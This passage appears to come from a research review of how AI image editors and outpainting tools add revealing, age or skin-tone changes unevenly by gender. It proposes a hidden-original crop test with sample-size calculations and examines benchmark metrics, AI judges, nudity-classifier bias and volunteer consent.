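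The decoded words and the finished pictures agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. For gender alone, two unrelated sources would agree 50% of the time if each produced equal numbers of men and women, and 58% of the time if each produced 70% men. The link between the words and the pictures may therefore be fairly weak.

Park and colleagues also found more demographic skew in four models that use a language model than in four that don't. The difference could come from the language model or from preference training. According to Mannering and colleagues' list, Qwen-Image, in the first group, had preference training, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 Kontext, in the second, did not. Removing the system prompt from a single model is a better test because the model's training stays the same.

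Prompt rewriting could easily explain why an editor adds a jacket to a "professional" headshot. It is a poor explanation for fills made when the user leaves the prompt box empty, as in Crikey's test of Photoshop, unless the software writes its own description.

### Remedies and a test to separate the explanations

If the defaults come from the training pictures, developers need to change the mix of pictures and retrain the model, which is expensive. Deleting explicit pictures isn't enough, for the reason given earlier.

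A biased reward is easier to correct. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each score according to the predicted attractiveness of the face. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. They tested the corrected scores but didn't train a generator on them. Yuan and colleagues combined several reward models, which helps when their biases differ in direction, as with brightness. It would help less with attractiveness, which most of the preference models reward. An editor's developers can also compare each edit with the original photo and deduct points whenever the person looks younger, paler or less dressed.

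Changing the system prompt takes the least effort. Park and colleagues had the language model write new instructions for each request, telling it to avoid stereotypes and vary any attributes the user hadn't specified. This reduced bias, and the pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before. An image editor, however, shouldn't vary everything the request leaves out, because a request for a new background doesn't mention the person's race but the photo shows it. Describing the person's visible features before the request, as Seo and colleagues did, suits editing better.

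Researchers could separate the explanations by testing one editor before and after its preference training, each time with and without the language model's additions. All four combinations would receive the same starting noise, the same cropped portraits of invented men and women with a range of skin tones, and the same requests, some of them blank.

Suppose the earlier version, without preference training or the language model, gives women revealing fills 10 percentage points more often than men. That gap would come from the training pictures, including any selection for appeal. If the gap grew to 25 points after preference training, the reward would account for the other 15. Any further change with the language model switched on would come from its rewriting. Repeating the preference training with a reward corrected for attractiveness would show whether attractiveness widened the gap.

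Outside researchers can rarely run this test because it requires the version of the editor from before preference training, which developers usually have. *JoyAI-Image*, for instance, includes scores for a version that had only supervised training.

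## How unrequested embellishment can be measured

To measure how often an editor adds revealing details, researchers need a rule for what counts as an addition. They can compare the finished picture with the original photo, the request, or what viewers expect, and these comparisons can give different counts.

The generated strip of Laraki's poster differed from the original photo in three ways: the blouse was open further down, its pockets were missing and a hint of underwear showed. Only two of these count as embellishments when the strip is compared with the request instead, because a blouse without pockets is as plain as any other. People who saw only the poster might have counted just the underwear, since many conference speakers leave a button or two undone.

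Viewers can also report embellishment where the other comparisons find none. If a tool correctly restores the bare legs of the swimmer cropped at her chest, it has added nothing false or unnecessary. A viewer who considers bare legs immodest may still object, and software that detects skin may flag the legs.

Researchers can show that a plausible detail is false only by checking the original image, but often nobody has it. When a user asks for a "professional" headshot, no original image shows the new clothes, so researchers have to decide what the request required. Viewers' expectations matter for the depicted person's reputation, but they include stereotypes. Viewers who expect a young female politician to show her midriff won't count a bare midriff as an addition.

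### What editing benchmarks measure

General benchmarks mostly check whether an editor made the requested change. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* has a separate check for each of 16 kinds of edit. To check that an object was removed, a vision-language model looks for it in the finished picture. An editor that removed a bag but also opened the shirt behind it would pass that check.

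He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Evolution*, give each request its own checklist, which can include things that should stay the same. A judge model has to explain its deductions on each item before it gives any overall marks. This leaves a record of what went wrong, but the total can hide it. For edits to a single photo, the total is

0.6 × goal + 0.2 × preservation + 0.2 × visual quality,

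with each part marked out of 5, minus a penalty for errors specific to the task. With no such penalty, an edit that scored 5 for the goal and for quality but 0 for preservation would get 4.0. The best model in the test averaged 4.08.

*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) avoids this by scoring identity, instructions and quality separately. A separate score can still miss unrequested changes. One scale in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* has the judge penalise every unrequested change to the colour, material or action of the object being edited, and ignore everything else. If the judge took the dalmatian to be that object, the changes to Smith's face would not lower the editor's score on this scale.

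Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*, do without a judge by setting tasks that have exactly one right answer. A program draws coloured shapes, writes an instruction such as recolouring a triangle, and produces the correct result. The test has 1,920 of these problems, covering 20 operations. Every pixel either should change or should stay the same, so the score is

correctly edited pixels / (pixels that should change + pixels that wrongly changed elsewhere).

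A pixel is correct if its colour is close enough to the right one. Xu and colleagues average the score over 11 levels of tolerance, starting with an exact match. Suppose an editor correctly recolours 9,000 of a triangle's 10,000 pixels but also alters 20,000 pixels of background. It scores 9,000 out of 30,000 (the triangle plus the altered background), or 30%, although 90% of the triangle is correct.

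The best of the 11 models, Google's Nano Banana 2, scored 17.1%, followed by OpenAI's GPT Image 2 with 16.3%. Some of the errors came from failed edits, but the models also changed far too many pixels. When the region to edit was at least 256 by 256 pixels, they typically changed one to eight times as many pixels as they should have, depending on the model. For regions smaller than 32 by 32, they changed 50 to 1,400 times as many. For a 700-pixel region, 1,400 times as many would be 93% of a 1,024-by-1,024 canvas. The count ignores slight colour differences, so rounding errors don't explain the excess.

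Hong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *DLEBench*, tested small edits on realistic pictures. They gave ten editors 1,889 tasks, mostly involving objects that filled less than 1% of the picture, such as a scarf on someone in a crowd. A four-point scale names the kind of failure:

1. The editor changed the wrong object or place.
2. It found the object but did the wrong thing to it.
3. It made the requested change but also altered other features of the object.
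4. It made the change and nothing else.

Gemini 3 Pro, Step1X-Edit and UniWorld-V2 often scored 3, which Hong and colleagues call "over modification". An editor can score 3 only if it finds the object and makes the requested change, and several of the others mostly failed to find the object, so frequent 3s don't make these three the worst editors. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average for following instructions, at 49 out of 100.

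A second scale covers the rest of the picture. GPT-Image-1 scored 35 out of 100 on it and Bagel 86, although GPT-Image-1 followed instructions better. Hong and colleagues think that GPT-Image-1 tends to alter other things when it can't find its target, while Bagel leaves the picture alone.

### Why counting pixels isn't enough

Some researchers count changed pixels in photographs too. *Edit-GRPO* (2026) uses an "unchanged ratio", the share of pixels outside the edited region that stay almost the same. If an editor asked to change the background of a million-pixel portrait also adds a glimpse of a bra measuring 60 by 40 pixels, it alters 2,400 pixels there, or 0.24% of the picture. Another editor that leaves the woman alone but brightens a table filling 20% of the frame alters over 80 times as many pixels and scores worse, although most people would much prefer the brighter table.

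Outpainting is also hard to measure because the new strip has no single correct set of pixels. Even if a tool had restored Laraki's shirt with the right buttons and pockets, the folds in the fabric and nearly every pixel would have differed from the original. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with several right answers may need a more complex measure. For a portrait, that means measuring features such as bare skin, underwear and body shape.

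### A test with a hidden original

None of these benchmarks crops a photo of a person and compares the restored part with the original. The test proposed below would do this, but nobody appears to have run it on a current editor.

1. Photographers take full-length pictures of consenting adults in clothes from a fixed set. The photos are new, so no tool can have learned from them.
2. A program crops each photo at the neck, the middle of the chest or the hips.
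3. The tool extends the crop to the original frame with the prompt box empty. If the tool requires a prompt, every photo gets the same neutral one. The researchers save every option it offers.
4. The researchers score the fill and the hidden part of the original in the same way.

The simplest score for exposure is the skin exposure ratio, which is the share of a person's visible area that is bare skin of the body. For each group of people,

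excess = average of (exposure in the fill − exposure in the original),

and the difference in treatment is

gap = excess for women − excess for men.

Suppose exposure averages 12% in the hidden parts of the women's photos and 20% in the fills, while for men the averages are 10% and 11%. The fills exceed the original photos by 8 points for women and 1 point for men, so the gap is 7 points. Comparing only the fills would give a gap of 9 points, which wrongly attributes to the tool a 2-point difference in what the women and men were actually wearing.

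A tool can produce a positive excess without favouring bare skin. If every volunteer wears a long coat, the tool can only err towards more exposure, so even random guesses will produce an excess. The clothes should therefore include shorts and swimwear as well as suits, in the same proportions for men and women.

Settings and crops need matching too, because otherwise a response to a beach or a tight crop could look like a response to gender. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* deliberately didn't match clothes, lighting or backgrounds, because these vary with demographics in real photo collections and matching them could introduce its own distortion. That concern is reasonable when researchers have to pick from existing photos, since the matched people may be unusual, but it matters less when they can give every volunteer the same grey T-shirt. Women's ordinary clothes differ from men's,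 though, so a second test with volunteers in their own clothes would better show how often the problem arises in practice.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If a tool exposes half the women too much and covers the other half too much, its excess may be zero. The results should therefore include the shares of photos with clearly more revealing and clearly more modest fills. Nair and colleagues compared whole distributions of overediting rates between groups, using a measure of how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other. This measure can detect a difference that the averages miss, but not its direction.

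The same subtraction works for other features:

- **Body shape:** the width of the chest, waist and hips relative to the head, compared with the original. This would detect the "enormous breasts" that Photoshop gave Laraki.
- **Age:** the average age that people guess from the restored picture, minus the average that others guess from the original.
- **Skin tone:** the lightness of the generated arms or legs, minus the lightness of the real ones. Both belong in the same scene, so a brighter background can't explain a difference as easily as it can when an editor replaces the whole setting.

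These scores should stay separate. A combined score could let an editor make up for lightening people's skin by getting their waists right.

### How many photos the test needs

Suppose the tool produces a clearly more revealing fill for 5% of men's photos and 10% of women's. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The standard approximation for the number of photos in each group is

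n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. For rates of 5% and 10%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431.

The test therefore needs about 430 photos of women and 430 of men. A bigger difference, such as 5% versus 20%, would take just over 70 photos per group, while telling 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 per group. These figures are for a single kind of crop, so a researcher who wants separate answers for headshots and waist-length portraits needs that many of each.

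The photos also have to be independent, which in practice means one per person. It would be much cheaper to photograph 54 women and generate eight fills for each, for a total of 432. But fills of the same photo share a face, a garment and a crop, and tend to go wrong together. If the correlation between them is ρ and each photo has m fills, the fills are worth

total number of fills / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

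independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 432 fills are worth only 96. The early crop tests, with five or fewer people per gender, were far too small for anything but a very large difference.

Repeated fills are still useful, because they show how much the result for one photo depends on chance.

### The average option and the worst one

Photoshop can offer three variations at once, so researchers have to decide which one to score. For example, one tool might add 5 percentage points of exposure to all three options, while another adds 15 points to the third and nothing to the first two. Both have an average excess of 5 points, but only the second tool always lets a careful user avoid the added exposure.

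The average across options, the worst option and the best option measure different things. The best option matters most to those who rely on the user's review, because it shows whether the user had anything suitable to pick. The worst option matters more to those who think the person in the picture sets the limits, because the tool has already made it and a careless or malicious user can publish it. It also shows what a hurried newsroom might broadcast.

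The more fills a tool shows, the more likely at least one is revealing. A comparison between tools therefore needs the same number of fills from each, even if one tool normally shows three and the other shows one. Researchers can separately report how often users see a revealing fill under each tool's normal settings.

### Whether AI judges agree with people

If the test covers 860 photos with three options each, there are 2,580 fills to score. Many studies use a vision-language model for such work. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found correlations of 0.57 to 0.70 between a model's ratings and people's, about as high as those between different people's ratings, but the model's ratings were too lenient on visual defects such as glitches at boundaries. In *ImageEdit-R1* (2026), the correlation between model and human scores was 0.66 for carrying out the request and 0.59 for preserving the rest of the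 picture. The model's preservation scores were stricter, averaging 2.26 out of 3 compared with 2.73 for people's.

The choice of judge makes a big difference. *VETO* (2026) compared two models' judgments of whether edits had succeeded with the majority view of five people. Agreement, measured by kappa (κ), where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.22 for Qwen.

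Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and models compared pairs of pictures for how strongly they expressed a value. The models agreed with one another fairly well (κ = 0.55), but even the best of them agreed less well with the majority of people (κ = 0.30). People found the two pictures about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, while the majority of models did so in only five. A model that rarely rates pictures as equal could report a difference between an original and a fill that most people would consider equally modest. Models may also share this fault, which weakens the case for averaging two companies' models, as *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* did to reduce the effect of any one model's bias.

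Better instructions help both people and models score edits. Hong and colleagues had their human raters practise on 100 edits and settle their disagreements before scoring, and the raters then agreed very closely. A model matched their scores best when it saw only the relevant part of the picture alongside a correct version. The hidden original can serve as the correct version, so a judge of Laraki's portrait could compare two crops of the blouse and answer narrow questions, such as how many buttons are undone.

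### Whether nudity classifiers treat women and men alike

A classifier trained to detect sexual content may make exposure easier to score, but some classifiers flag women more readily than men. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three classifiers on photos that were all safe for work. On a collection of web pictures, one wrongly flagged 18.5% of the photos of women and 0.7% of the photos of men. On a second collection, its rates were 5.1% and 0.8%. Another classifier showed almost no difference on that second collection, so the size of the bias depends on both the classifier and the photos.

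Leu and colleagues didn't match the photos for clothing, so clothing may explain some of the difference. But they also found that women's faces influenced the classifiers more than men's bare torsos did. For artworks, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that two of three classifiers gave significantly more false alarms for works showing women.

The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) provides a closer comparison of people in similar clothes. A Microsoft tool scored a photo of two women in underwear 96% for "raciness" and a photo of two men in underwear 14%. Gianluca Mauro, who co-wrote the article, tested the tool on himself. He scored below 22% with a bare chest and 97% when he put on a bra, even though the bra covered some of his skin. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that initial results did not suggest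 disproportionately more false alarms for women. A few photos can't settle that question, and Microsoft may have changed the tool since.

A bias of this size could invalidate the test. Suppose a tool produces revealing fills for 5% of women and 5% of men, and a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 18.5% of the women's other fills and 0.7% of the men's, the first classifier's rates on the web pictures. The classifier would then flag about 23% of the women's fills and 6% of the men's, roughly a fourfold difference even though the true rates are equal.

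Scoring the hidden original with the same classifier removes part of the bias, because a woman's face raises the score of both pictures. Some bias remains if the same bare midriff raises the score more on a woman than on a man. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used one of these classifiers on generated people and acknowledged that such classifiers may flag more women than men. Without a correction, researchers can't separate the generator's bias from the classifier's.

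The categories can also be gendered. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) lists labels from the moderation company Hive, which has separate classes for female cleavage, female swimwear and shirtless men. A shirt unbuttoned to the same point could be classified differently on a woman than on a man.

Measuring the area of bare skin avoids most of these problems, but it counts a forearm the same as a midriff and misses a visible bra. A short checklist can add undone buttons, visible underwear, a bare midriff and the height of the hem. The judge should see only the body, since faces seem to cause much of the bias. Researchers can first test the judge for bias by having it score men and women in identical T-shirts and shorts. If the women score higher, the judge needs correcting before anyone uses it on a fill.

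### Testing on real people

The test may produce sexualised pictures of its volunteers, who can't know in advance what a tool will add. They need to agree to that risk specifically, and to know who will see the results and how to withdraw. Mauro's experiment met a high standard of consent because he was both a researcher and the subject. Using a commercial editor also usually means sending the photos to a company, which may keep them.

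*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* chose its source photos partly because the collection's licence allows researchers to alter them with generative models. But some of its requests portrayed people as disabled or in need of free meals, and the licence doesn't show that the people in the photos would have consented to that.

Asking for consent affects who takes part. A woman who covers her hair or arms for religious reasons has more to lose than most people from an edit that exposes them, so she is more likely to decline. The volunteers would then under-represent the people most seriously affected by the tool's mistakes. Researchers also have to exclude children, because the test could sexualise them, so they can't use it to measure how a tool treats a 15-year-old.

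Computer-generated people, like those in the iGPT test, avoid much of this. A researcher can generate pictures of 430 women and 430 men in the same clothes, crop them, and treat the full versions as the originals. But a tool may handle generated pictures differently from camera photos. A sensible compromise is to run the main test on generated people and a smaller one on photos of volunteers, to see whether the results agree.

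That would also make the results easier to publish. Leu and colleagues didn't measure how often classifiers miss real nudity, partly because of the ethics of downloading and possessing such pictures, and a team that tests an expand tool may end up with similar pictures of its own volunteers. The team could publish the fills for generated people, except any explicit ones, but only scores for the volunteers. Outsiders would have to trust those scores unless the volunteers allowed a second team to check the pictures.
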